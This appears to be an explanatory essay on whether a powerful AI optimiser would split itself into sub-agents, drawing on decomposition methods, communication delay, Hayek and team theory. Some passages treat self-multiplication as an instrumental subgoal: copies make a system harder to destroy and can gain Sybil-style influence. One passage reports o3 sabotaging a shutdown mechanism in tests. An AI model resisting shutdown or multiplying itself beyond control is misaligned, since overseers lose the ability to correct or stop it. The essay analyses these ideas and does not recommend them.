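# Would a large AI system split itself into specialised sub-agents?

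## What it would mean for an AI system to split itself

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. Many current agents work in groups. One language model, called the orchestrator, divides a task, hands the pieces to other models or to other instances of itself, and combines the results. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on telling AI agents apart, cites the developers of the Kimi K2.5 model, who say such a group can have up to 100 sub-agents.

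Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have usually pictured a powerful future AI as a single agent. Some writers in online discussions of alignment disagree. They expect an AI with one goal and a very large domain to split into many smaller agents, because splitting would serve the goal better than growing as one unit. They call this multiplication a convergent instrumental subgoal, meaning a step that helps with almost any final goal, as acquiring money or energy does.

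The case for splitting rests partly on efficiency, since several small, simple agents may complete several tasks with fewer resources than one large agent capable of all of them. A system that covers a wide area cannot control every action from one point, especially when distance delays signals. A population is harder to destroy than an individual, and its members can try different strategies. Copying also lets the system add capability without having to align a new kind of agent, because a copy begins with the original's goals. A more capable successor might have different goals, a problem that human developers face. Finally, having many agents can bring influence wherever it depends on the number of participants. In a Sybil attack, one party gains such influence by posing as many, for instance through thousands of false accounts.

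Some of these reasons are weaker than they seem. Critics pointed out that a program running on millions of computers, with its important data on several drives, keeps running after half the machines fail, only more slowly. This safety comes from spreading out the hardware, and the program remains one agent. An AI can also open a million accounts without becoming a million agents. The reason about alignment holds only for a system that understands its own workings too poorly to build a successor with the same goals, and one critic expected that condition to be temporary.

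The arguments from cost and reach hold up better. Another writer combined them into a stronger claim, that a growing AI must delegate or run into computational and physical limits, and that its delegates help only if they use local computation, memory and data. On this view, the parts must differ from one another, which is also why the writer worried about their loyalty.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability) to superintelligence. According to its calculations, ten more years of growth at the recent rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, enough to run ten billion AI instances for each one running today. If anything like that happens, it will be easy to run many instances, but that doesn't show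 that a system would have a reason to make them separate agents.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork" AGI, in which agents that each fall short of general intelligence have complementary skills, and general intelligence arises mainly from their interaction. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that a group of cooperating agents may surpass any one of them by so much that it becomes useful to regard the whole group as one AGI. In both scenarios separate agents combine, whereas splitting turns one system into many. The claim that a system would split itself is easier to defend in one respect, because such a system can choose the data and objective each part starts with, while a patchwork is limited to the agents that already exist.

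### One goal, one authority, many parts

A global optimiser chooses its actions everywhere to serve one overall objective. This is different from a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. His examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. A moral code would also count if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it.

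Something can be a singleton without being a global optimiser, or the reverse. A liberal world republic would be a singleton but not a global optimiser, because its citizens would pursue their own aims and nobody would arrange their actions around one objective. An AI that ran all of one company's operations for profit would be a global optimiser within that company, but it would not be a singleton, since rivals and governments would remain outside its control.

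Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine that was a singleton might only enforce a few background conditions. It might even deliberately increase the diversity within its domain if that served its goals. An AI could therefore split into any number of parts and the result could still be a singleton, provided that one agency kept final authority. Bostrom adds that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach.

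### Five grades of division

"Splitting" can refer to very different arrangements, ranging from trivial to irreversible. Much of the disagreement about whether a large AI system would split itself arises because writers have different arrangements in mind.

1. Parallel computation. One program spreads its calculation over many processors. As Arbel and colleagues note, even a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world.
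2. Modules. A module does a fixed job and pursues no objective of its own across situations. An example is a program that predicts the shape of a protein, which a planning system calls when it needs a shape and otherwise leaves idle.
3. Copies. A copy is a second running instance of the same system, identical at the start but with its own later experience. Two conversations with the same language model have the same weights (the numbers that training produced) but a different context, the text that the model has before it and that serves as its working memory. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), a proposal for authenticating agents on networks, gives every copied agent a new identity for this reason: it diverges from its parent over time.
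4. Sub-agents. A sub-agent chooses its own actions towards an assigned objective, using its own memory or data. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes such a system for a company with delayed deliveries. A small orchestrator breaks up the request, a logistics agent searches the company's database for the affected shipments, and a legal agent trained on contract law works out who is liable.
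5. Independent agents. These have left the control of the centre, which can neither redirect nor recall them. A space colony that its founders can no longer command is the plainest case.

A copy becomes a sub-agent once it receives its own task and data. Arbel and colleagues begin with a story in which a household AI, asked to speed up a slow internet connection, creates seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network's performance while others consult an outside service. The copies start with identical weights, but within minutes they have different jobs and memories.

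### Four tests

Four questions separate the grades: who decides, who holds the data, whose objective the part serves, and who can revoke the arrangement.

| Grade | Who decides | Who holds the data | Whose objective | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel computation | The one program | The one program | The system's | The centre, at once |
| Module | The system that calls it | The module may have its own store | The caller's | The caller |
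| Copy | Each copy, by the same procedure | Common up to the copying, separate afterwards | The same, unless the goal refers to its holder | Depends on the rights the copy received |
| Sub-agent | The sub-agent, within its autonomy | The sub-agent, at least in part | An assigned one, meant to serve the whole | The centre |
| Independent agent | The agent | The agent | Its own | Nobody at the centre |

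Autonomy here means the range of decisions a sub-agent may make without the centre's approval. That range can be wide or narrow, so the difference between a module and a sub-agent is one of degree.

All four questions concern rights, information and aims rather than how well the work gets done. A simulation in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates why. Sixteen providers of route planning and sixteen exact copies of their planners serve eight customers, who post 64 tasks that compete for four slots of computing time. The simulation runs under three sets of rules. In one, the planners that execute tasks never hold an account. In another, a task can bind an original and its copies together, creating a single duty that all of them share. The routes, completion times and matching of tasks to slots are identical in all three runs, so watching only the work would not reveal whether a planner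 can own nothing or shares an obligation with its copies. However, these planners kept no memory from one task to the next. Copies that learn might also come to differ in how they work, which this simulation could not have detected.

The test of objectives is the hardest to apply. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether language-model agents meet the usual conditions for agency, says that identifying any agent requires clear criteria and a way to determine whether a given system satisfies them. Arbel and colleagues meet the first requirement by counting coherent sets of goals rather than bodies. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. Suppose the law punishes Anna whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, this will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat the twins as two agents. If each is content as long as one of them gets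 what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences to keep her free, and only a rule that treats the pair as one agent can deter them.

An AI would have no reliable way to check whether its sub-agents shared its goals. Nobody can yet infer a model's goals from its weights with any confidence, and Arbel and colleagues concede that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

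Even an exact copy may not share its original's objective if the goal is indexical, meaning that it refers to whoever holds it. An AI trained to be helpful might have the goal that the user gets help, or the goal that it gives the help itself. A copy would be an ally in pursuing the first goal but a competitor for the same user under the second. There is a little evidence on how current models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more when the experimenters added to the prompt that the machine held the only copy and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend their self-interested concern to copies. One sentence in a prompt seems like weak evidence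 for that, because the added wording also makes the shutdown sound final, and a model could react to that without any regard for copies.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, avoid the question of inner goals and go by behaviour. A group is one agent, on their account, when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. They build this up from a definition for single parts. Take a utility function $U$, a rule that scores outcomes. In the version they mainly use, a part with policy $s$ is an agent with respect to $U$ if

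$$s \in \arg\max_{s'} \; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid s', c\,] \quad \text{for every context } c,$$

where $c$ stands for how everything else in the system behaves. In words: whatever the rest does, the part responds with a policy that gives the best expected score. This alone is too generous, because anything at all maximises a $U$ that scores every outcome the same. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call the agency non-trivial only if the part behaves differently in at least two contexts.

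Their worked example is the actor-critic method in machine learning. An actor chooses an action $a$, which leads to a reward $r$. A critic predicts the reward as $y = q(a)$. The actor maximises the prediction $y$, and the critic tries to make the error between $y$ and $r$ small. Neither of them maximises $r$, but the pair, described as one agent, acts to maximise $r$, and they argue that this description is a valid simplification of the detailed one. The parts and the whole can therefore be correctly described as having different objectives. A system could split into sub-agents with narrow objectives and still be a single global optimiser when described as a whole. The actor-critic method is a favourable case, since its inventors fitted the two objectives to each other.

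### Two hard cases

The critics of the splitting claim mainly objected that its proponents had not explained what they meant by one agent and by several. One critic gave two cases to show the difficulty.

In the first thought experiment, someone cuts a human brain in half, puts the halves in separate tanks, and joins them by a slow link that loses part of the signal. Is this one agent or two? The critic added that each half of a severed brain still works to some extent on its own, so perhaps ordinary people are already two agents.

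The twist makes no difference under the test of decisions, because what each half could do alone is irrelevant while the two are connected and every choice draws on both. In an ordinary brain the fibres between the halves are quick enough for that, and the arrangement resembles parallel computation. In the tanks, it depends on whether the link is fast enough for the choice being made. When a reply has to come faster than the link allows, the half that receives the stimulus decides alone, using data that the other half does not have. Some of those data never reach the other half, because the link is lossy. The objective is still that of one person, at least on the day of the operation. Neither half is in charge of the other, so nobody can revoke anything. The result most resembles two copies that began with a common past and now accumulate separate ones, except that the halves of a brain were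 never identical. The case also shows that the fourth test makes sense only where there is a centre.

The second case is a program that runs on one computer on Earth and another on Mars. Each machine makes small decisions in less time than a signal takes to travel between them, which the critic put at eight minutes. The large, slow plans run across both machines, which exchange raw internal content without translating it into any language. The critic's answer to whether this makes two agents was "kind of".

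The tests allow a more definite answer, but it depends on the decision being made. For plans that take months, one program decides using pooled data and a single objective, so the two computers are doing parallel computation. For decisions due within seconds, the computer on Mars acts alone on what it has observed, so it acts as a sub-agent. Earth can change the program on Mars, but each change takes eight minutes to arrive, and during that time Earth cannot call back the Mars computer any more than it could an independent agent. How far the parts of a system grow apart also depends on whether they can exchange raw content, so two systems with the same delay can differ a good deal. Earth can have everything Mars observes in full eight minutes later, whereas the half-brains lose something in every exchange.

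### The argument in premises

The case for splitting then comes to this:

1. Dividing the work makes it cheaper.
2. The parts need data of their own, and the autonomy to act on them.
3. Coordination (dividing the work, exchanging information, combining results) costs less than division gains.
4. The centre can prevent goal drift, a gradual departure of the parts' aims from the goal it gave them, or else the gains make the drift worth bearing.

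So a global optimiser with a very large domain splits into sub-agents.

As it stands the argument has a gap. Write $G_k$ for what the system gains from division of grade $k$, $C_k$ for the coordination cost and $D_k$ for the expected loss from drift. The net value of that grade is

$$N_k = G_k - C_k - D_k.$$

If the premises are true, $N_k$ is positive for sub-agents, which means that sub-agents are better than an undivided system. But the system could also run its computation in parallel, or call modules, and leave all the decisions in one place. Sub-agents are the best option only if their net value exceeds that of every other grade, and proponents rarely make that comparison. It therefore matters which grade each premise supports.

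Efficiency is a reason for an AI system to use parallel computation and modules, and to use copies where the same job recurs in many places. It doesn't justify letting any part make decisions, because a planner can hand a calculation to a thousand processors and gain the efficiency while keeping control.

The argument for sub-agents depends on the premise that parts of the system need both local data and autonomy, and a part can need one without the other. A part with its own data can still be a module rather than a sub-agent, as a database that answers queries is. A part needs autonomy only if the centre could not decide as well or as soon, even if the part reported what it knew.

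The premise about coordination limits how far a system can divide, but it does not favour any one grade of division. The limit may differ between tasks within the same system. Where the parts of a problem depend on each other at every step, the premise may rule out sub-agents but not parallel computation.

Drift matters only when a part has an objective to drift from. Processors and modules have none, so the argument for splitting into them does not need the fourth premise. The premise becomes necessary for copies as their experiences diverge, and it is necessary for sub-agents from the start. If the centre can prevent drift by correcting or recalling its sub-agents, the premise supports creating sub-agents but not independent agents. If the centre only judges that the drift is worth accepting, the same reasoning may extend to independent agents, including colonies that it will never command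 again.

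## When a problem costs less to solve in parts

The idea that dividing a task makes it less work has a precise version in computing. For many problems, the time a computer needs grows faster than the size of the problem, so one problem ten times as large takes far longer than ten small ones.

Suppose a problem with $n$ variables (the quantities the computer has to choose) costs $n^3$ steps. Ten equal blocks have $n/10$ variables each, and solving all ten costs

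$$10 \times \left(\frac{n}{10}\right)^3 = \frac{n^3}{100}.$$

This is one hundredth of the original computation, even if one processor works through the blocks in turn. Running them on ten processors at once would cut the waiting time by another factor of ten but wouldn't reduce the computation. In the lecture notes *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008) explain that solving the parts in sequence saves computation only because the computation needed grows faster than linearly with problem size.

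Usually the blocks affect one another. If two of them need the same machine, their separate solutions may not fit together, and the system has to adjust something and solve the blocks again. Each round takes another hundredth of the computation needed to solve the whole problem at once, so after 100 rounds nothing has been saved, even before counting the messages between the blocks. In general, if computation grows with problem size $n$ as $n^p$, dividing a problem into $k$ equal blocks saves computation only if their solutions fit together in fewer than $k^{p-1}$ rounds. When computation is proportional to size, $p = 1$, and a single round takes as much computation as solving the whole problem at once.

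### Planning a whole economy

Cosma Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) works through a very large case. It concerns the Soviet hope of running an economy by linear programming, a method of maximising a weighted sum of outputs within linear limits on resources. For $n$ variables, $m$ constraints and a tolerated error $\epsilon$, the best guarantee Shalizi gives is a number of steps proportional to

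$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\epsilon).$$

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, the solving time grows as $n^{3.5}$, so a problem a thousand times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer can plan for 12 million variables in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same product in different places as different variables. With only a thousand locations, a single plan would take about a thousand years. If the locations were independent, a thousand separate plans would take less than 17 minutes.

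Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because the amount of computation depends only logarithmically on the error. Genewein and colleagues calculated a ten-billion-fold growth in computing power over a decade, which would allow only about 720 times as many variables at this rate. Shalizi also doubts that planners could ever settle how much each product is worth, but a global optimiser has its objective from the start, so only the computational difficulty carries over.

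### Nearly separate parts

A problem is separable when its parts share no variables or constraints. Shalizi argues that a national economy is not separable, because every industry needs labour from the same limited supply.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes a weaker condition, near-decomposability. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. A few hours after a disturbance, the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. The rooms take several days to reach nearly the same temperature, and one thermometer in each is enough to track the change.

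Simon also shows how much a solver can gain when it can settle the parts one at a time. His example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Trying combinations blindly would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500, because each click confirms one dial regardless of the other nine. Without the clicks, giving each dial to a different agent would not help.

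Simon says that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but that such systems are far from rare in nature. He finds near-decomposability in economies too, where the price of a good depends mostly on a few other goods and on aggregates such as the average price level. His one exception is consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy.

All the parts of a plan can affect each other without sharing much detail, so this need not contradict Shalizi. A sawmill and a bakery compete for workers, but planning the bakery requires knowing only how scarce workers are, not anything about planks. A large AI system could divide its planning in a case like this, but it would struggle to do so if one part's best choice depended on the details of all the others.

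Weak links may also matter more than they appear to. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's later work, raises non-linearity as a problem for his view. A small leak of heat in the building has a small effect, but in a chaotic system a tiny influence from one part can eventually change another part completely. A planner who ignored that influence would be wrong about more than details.

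### Small steps for language models

Errors can also make long tasks take disproportionately more time. Simon imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts, with a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part. When interrupted, the first loses the whole unfinished watch, while the second, who builds stable units of ten parts, loses only the current unit. Simon estimates that the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

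Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied a similar idea to language models. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves. The leading models in earlier tests had solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues gave each call to a model a single move, with just the information needed for it. They sampled several answers for every move until one answer was $k$ votes ahead, and discarded responses with warning signs such as a faulty format. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

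$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, requiring a lead of three votes gives about one expected error in the whole task, and requiring a lead of four gives about a 1% chance of any error. The real system used relatively small models and completed the million moves without a mistake.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to being solved in steps, because the positions of the disks show everything that matters about the previous moves. Meyerson and colleagues also took the division into steps as given, and they say that how to find a good division automatically is an open question. A system facing an unfamiliar problem would also need computation to search for one.

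Long texts are harder to divide because related facts may be far apart. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, distinguish three sources of error: information that depends on several chunks of the text at once, mistakes in combining the answers, and the model's declining accuracy as the text gets longer. They prove that if a single model's error grows faster than linearly with length while the error per chunk stays bounded, dividing the text produces less error beyond some length. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the experiments matter more.

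Xu and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on six tasks with texts of up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of words). Splitting the text generally helped with summaries, question answering and finding the $k$th largest or smallest number in a list. Weaker models working on chunks could beat a stronger one that read everything at once. For simple look-ups, the size of the chunks made little difference. Splitting did not help when the model had to name a masked character in a script, because the clues were spread over so many chunks that the partial answers lost them. Newer models may handle longer texts well, in which case splitting would start to help only with texts longer than those where it helped these models.

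Even where splitting works, somebody has to choose the right question for each part. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, each worker has to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, because the two smallest in the whole list may be in the same chunk. Asking only for the second-smallest in each chunk isn't enough.

### Agreement through prices

When parts share a resource, a centre can coordinate them by putting a price on it. Boyd and colleagues call this dual decomposition, and trace decomposition in optimisation back to work on large linear programs in the 1960s, which includes the method of George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe. The procedure has four steps:

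1. The centre announces a price for the shared resource.
2. Each part finds its best plan, counting the price as a cost, and reports how much it would use.
3. The centre raises the price if the total exceeds the supply, and lowers it if some of the supply is left over.
4. The parts solve their problems again at the new price, until the total matches the supply.

Suppose two parts share 6 units. The first gains $12x - x^2$ from $x$ units, and the second gains $8y - y^2$ from $y$ units. At a price $\lambda$ per unit, the first does best with $x = (12 - \lambda)/2$ and the second with $y = (8 - \lambda)/2$. If the centre starts at zero and raises the price each time by half the excess, the rounds go like this:

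| Price | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 6.5 |
| 4 (the limit) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A central planner would get the same answer. Putting $y = 6 - x$ into the combined payoff gives $12 + 16x - 2x^2$, which is highest at $x = 4$, with a total of 44. The price doesn't reduce this total, because the payment stays within the system. With a price, the centre needs only the amounts, not the two payoff formulas, which is why economists associate prices with Friedrich Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge.

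Alternatively, the centre can set the amounts and have each part report what one more unit would be worth. Boyd and colleagues call this primal decomposition. With 3 units each, an extra unit is worth about 6 to the first part and 2 to the second, so the centre shifts units to the first. At 4 and 2 units, both values are 4, the same as the price. The amounts add up to 6 in every round, so the centre could stop early and still have a workable plan.

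The number of rounds depends on how the centre adjusts the price. If it changed the price by twice the excess, the price would alternate between 0 and 8 forever. Boyd and colleagues warn that decentralised methods can be much slower than central ones. A variant called the method of multipliers converges much better, but the parts can no longer solve their problems separately, as Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg (2021) explain in their lecture notes. Later methods recover some of that separation.

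Shalizi adds that, as far as anyone knows, computing the best prices for a whole economy is as hard as computing the best plan, so using prices doesn't automatically reduce the computation. Trades between pairs can approach an equilibrium much faster, in time proportional to $n^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$, but which equilibrium they approach depends on the sequence of trades.

### Where prices fail

The example works because each extra unit is worth less to a part than the one before. With constant returns, the right price may not be enough to settle how much each part uses. If the two parts gained $3x$ and $3y$, the right price would be 3, and every amount would then be equally good for both. Davenport and Romberg rule this out by requiring the problem to have only one solution at the best prices. Linear programs often violate this condition, so the centre has to do more than announce a price. In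 the Dantzig-Wolfe method, for example, it mixes the plans that the parts propose.

Indivisible choices cause a worse failure. Suppose three jobs compete for 4 units of a resource. One large job needs 3 units and yields 9, while two small jobs need 2 units each and yield 5 each. The best plan runs both small jobs, for a total yield of 10. The small jobs break even at a price of 2.5 per unit and the large job at 3, so any price low enough for the small jobs also brings in the large one, and no price leads to the best plan.

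Increasing returns have a similar effect. Suppose two parts share 6 units, and gain $x^2$ and $y^2$ from the $x$ and $y$ units they receive. The best plan gives all 6 to one part. But at any price below 6 per unit, both parts would want all the units, and at any price above 6, neither would want any. Such cases are common because fixed costs are enough to create increasing returns. Shalizi's example is a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which uses fuel and a crew even when nearly empty.

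Problems with increasing returns are also hard for a central planner, because no general-purpose method solves them efficiently. Shalizi cites the economist Joseph Stiglitz's point that if markets worked as well as standard theory claims, central planning would have worked too. The fact that prices coordinate the parts perfectly under certain conditions is therefore a poor reason to prefer the parts to a central planner.

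The method also fails when the blocks are densely linked. Every shared quantity needs its own price, so if most variables in each block also appear in other blocks, finding the prices becomes a problem about as large as the original. Boyd and colleagues accordingly say that fixing the shared quantities centrally works well when there are few of them.

### Work that several problems share

Critics of the splitting claim pointed out that solving ten versions of a problem can take less than ten times the work of solving one. For example, a standard method for solving 1,000 linear equations takes roughly a billion steps to process the coefficients, then about a million for each set of constants. Ten agents that each processed the same coefficients separately would take about ten billion steps in total, while one program that processed them once would take about a tenth of that.

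Work on one problem can help solve a similar one. Simon names previous experience as one of two ways to narrow a search, since a solver can start with the paths that led to an earlier solution. An AI system that gave each sub-agent a private memory would lose some of this benefit unless the agents shared their results. Sharing can require many more messages as agents are added.

A program can reuse common work and still gain from small blocks. The program with the linear equations does this by keeping the ten problems separate, since merging them into one with 10,000 unknowns would take far more computation. An AI system could get both advantages by dividing its calculations among many processes and keeping the results in one store. This gives it a reason to run many processes, but not to give each one its own memory.

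### From divided computation to sub-agents

The parts in the price example are modules by the tests of data, objective and control. They keep no memory between rounds and take no action in the world, and the centre can rewrite their payoffs at any time. The whole procedure could run as a short loop in one program. The parts would still pass the behavioural test for agents of Jørgensen and colleagues, because each has its own payoff and makes the best response to any price.

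The technical vocabulary hides the difference between dividing up a computation and creating separate agents. Boyd's slides *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* describe "devices/processors/agents" that solve a large problem by passing small messages, as if the three words were interchangeable. In another set of slides, Boyd uses prices to control traffic on a network. Each flow of traffic sets its rate according to the sum of the prices on the links it passes through. The method is decentralised, but the flows have no aims beyond following the formula. Meyerson and colleagues likewise call each call to their model a microagent, although it makes only one move. They describe their result as an advantage of many agents over one, but a single agent that called the same model a million times and used the same voting would get the same result.

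A better argument for sub-agents comes from a shortcut that Shalizi considers. Planners could ignore many of the links and let each processor solve its own problem as though the others didn't exist. Each processor would then be very much like a firm, he writes, with a scope set by how much information it can process. The system would act on each processor's answer, rather than treat it as a proposal for the centre to adjust in the next round, even though some of the plans would clash.

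A global optimiser might take this shortcut when the parts needed too many rounds to agree. This would give them some autonomy, but perhaps only briefly. A firm keeps its accounts and interests from one year to the next, whereas the optimiser could divide the problem differently for each decision. The saving in computation is no reason to keep the old parts. Whether the optimiser has time to wait for agreement depends on how soon it has to act and how long its messages take to arrive.

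## Distance, delay and local knowledge

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. Even that is slow for a processor, which at three billion cycles a second gets through almost a third of a cycle while light crosses a chip three centimetres wide. An exchange between computers on opposite sides of the world takes about a quarter of a second. A signal from Earth takes about 3 minutes to reach Mars when the planets are closest and about 22 minutes when they are furthest apart, so a question and its answer take between 6 and 44 minutes.

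How much a delay matters depends on how much happens while the message travels. During a quarter-second delay, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second would write 25. With that delay, one system could supervise warehouses on every continent without falling far behind, but it could not react fast enough to catch a falling box across an ocean.

### Why a faster mind is further from its own parts

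*Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence*, an online essay from about 2011, compares the delay of a message with the time a mind needs for one basic step of thought. For a human brain, that step takes about a millisecond, roughly the shortest interval between two firings of a nerve cell. A message now takes a few hundred steps to travel around the world, which is short enough for a conversation. When messengers needed months to cross a continent, the trip took more than a billion steps. Groups came up with new ideas and expressions faster than they could pass them on, and dialects grew into separate languages.

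An electronic mind that thought a million times as fast as a person would find messages between its distant parts almost as slow as people found long-distance messages before the telegraph. The table gives the one-way delay and how long it would seem to such a mind and to one a billion times as fast as a person.

| Distance | Actual delay | At a million times human speed | At a billion times human speed |
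|---|---|---|---|
| Across a 3 cm chip | 0.1 billionths of a second | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Halfway round the world by optical fibre | 0.1 seconds | 28 hours | 3 years |
| Earth to Mars, closest | 3 minutes | 6 years | 5,700 years |
| Earth to Mars, furthest | 22 minutes | 42 years | 42,000 years |

To the fastest of these minds, light would seem to move at 30 centimetres a second. The essay's figure is ten times too high, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. To make decisions as a unit, the core of such a mind would have to fit into a desktop computer's case or something smaller. According to the essay, strong singletons would be unlikely or impossible at such speeds.

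Readers of the essay replied that an AI could wait for its messages or think more slowly. Delay also does no harm unless something relevant changes in the meantime. A very fast mind that grew wheat on two continents could do days' worth of thinking during each exchange between them, but the wheat would be the same. The essay's argument is strongest where events move as fast as the AI thinks. One reader gave the example of electronic markets, where trading machines beyond a certain distance apart cannot usefully coordinate because prices change before the message arrives.

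The parts of an AI system might themselves change quickly. If each part learns and makes new plans at full speed, the others' information about it is always out of date. But such a system has already let its parts learn and plan separately, so the outdated information cannot be its original reason for doing so.

### Old information against partial information

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when a distant part should decide for itself. Suppose conditions at a site wander at random, with a variance that grows by 1 each minute. The best action matches the current conditions, and the loss is the square of the error. An order from the centre rests on information one round trip old, because the observation has to reach the centre and the order has to come back. If the round trip takes $T$ minutes, the expected loss is $T$. A site that decides for itself has fresh information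 about its own conditions, but it loses 10 units because it cannot see what the other sites are doing. It should therefore decide for itself when the round trip takes more than 10 minutes.

Central control loses 6 units when the round trip is 6 minutes, which is better than local control, and 44 units when it is 44 minutes, which is much worse. The two are equal at 10 minutes, so an optimiser with these numbers would run Mars from Earth while the planets were close and switch to local control while they were far apart. If conditions changed five times as fast, the break-even point would fall to 2 minutes, and Mars should always be controlled locally.

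Conditions in the model can drift without limit, which makes central control look worse than it often is, because many quantities return to an average. If conditions at the site varied around a known average with a variance of 8, the centre could ignore all reports, order the action that suited the average, and lose only 8 units. Central control would then be better at any distance. But the site could also reduce its loss to less than 10 units by combining its own fresh information with old reports about the other sites. Distance is a reason to decide locally only when local events are quick and hard to predict, and when their effects outweigh those of the events elsewhere that the site doesn't know about.

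Processing information causes delay, just as sending it does. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, study a firm that estimates total demand from the reports of many sales offices. Many clerks can add up the reports in parallel, but somebody has to combine their results, which takes longer when there are more results to combine. A large firm may therefore act on older information than a small one. It also has advantages, because independent fluctuations partly cancel out in a large total and information about one market can help in forecasting another.

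A hierarchy can avoid some of the delay by letting lower offices make some of the decisions. Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, a preliminary paper, gives formulas for this. In a simple version, an office at level $h$ with $n$ workshops below it uses information of age

$$L = h + \log_2 n.$$

If it divides resources among $s$ subordinates, its work is worth $(s-1)\,b^{L}$, where $b$ is the share of the information's value that remains after one unit of time.

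Suppose there are 16 workshops, and information loses 10% of its value per unit of time, so that $b = 0.9$. A single office above all of them uses information of age 5, and its work is worth $15 \times 0.9^5$, or about 8.9. If we add four offices between the centre and the workshops, each in charge of four workshops, the new offices use information of age 3 and the centre uses information of age 6. The work of all five offices is worth $12 \times 0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^6$, or about 10.3. If the four additional offices cost 0.1 each, they are worth having. But if information loses only 1% of its value per unit of time, they add just 0.2, which is less than their total cost of 0.4, so the single office is better.

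Van Zandt finds the same pattern in general. When the environment changes faster, the best hierarchies become smaller and leave more decisions to lower levels. Faster processing has the opposite effect. An AI that thinks much faster than the world around it changes should therefore centralise. But Van Zandt and Radner point out that better information technology also speeds up a firm's competitive environment, so the AI would lose some of its speed advantage if its rivals were equally fast.

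### Knowledge that does not reach the centre

The best-known argument for local decisions comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he distinguishes scientific knowledge, which a group of experts might hold, from knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include a shipper who fills half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities. Their knowledge is useful only briefly and only to someone who can act on it.

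Hayek gives two reasons why a planner cannot just collect this knowledge. It has to reach the planner as statistics, which group together items that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. It also has to be used promptly, and a central board would need time to gather it all and issue orders. The planner must therefore leave some decisions to the "man on the spot", who also needs to know how scarce things are elsewhere and, in Hayek's solution, learns this from prices.

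The objection to statistics is weaker for an AI system, which could send its centre raw recordings from every sensor. It would still apply where a site collected more data than its link could carry, because the site would have to choose what to report. His point about the need for prompt action applies to an AI with the least change.

### One goal and separate decisions

People in an economy have different interests, so Hayek's argument alone doesn't show that the parts of a single optimiser would need to decide separately. The theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak introduced in the 1950s and developed with Roy Radner, assumes no conflict of interest. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, compares such members to "well-programmed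 robots". He adds that sending everything they know to one place would be wasteful, because the decision would not require much of it.

Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, sets out the problem. Member $i$ observes $x_i$ and acts by a rule $f_i$ that can use only that observation. Before anyone observes anything, the team chooses all the rules together to maximise its expected payoff:

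$$\max_{f_1,\dots,f_n} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U\big(f_1(x_1),\dots,f_n(x_n);\; x_1,\dots,x_n\big)\big].$$

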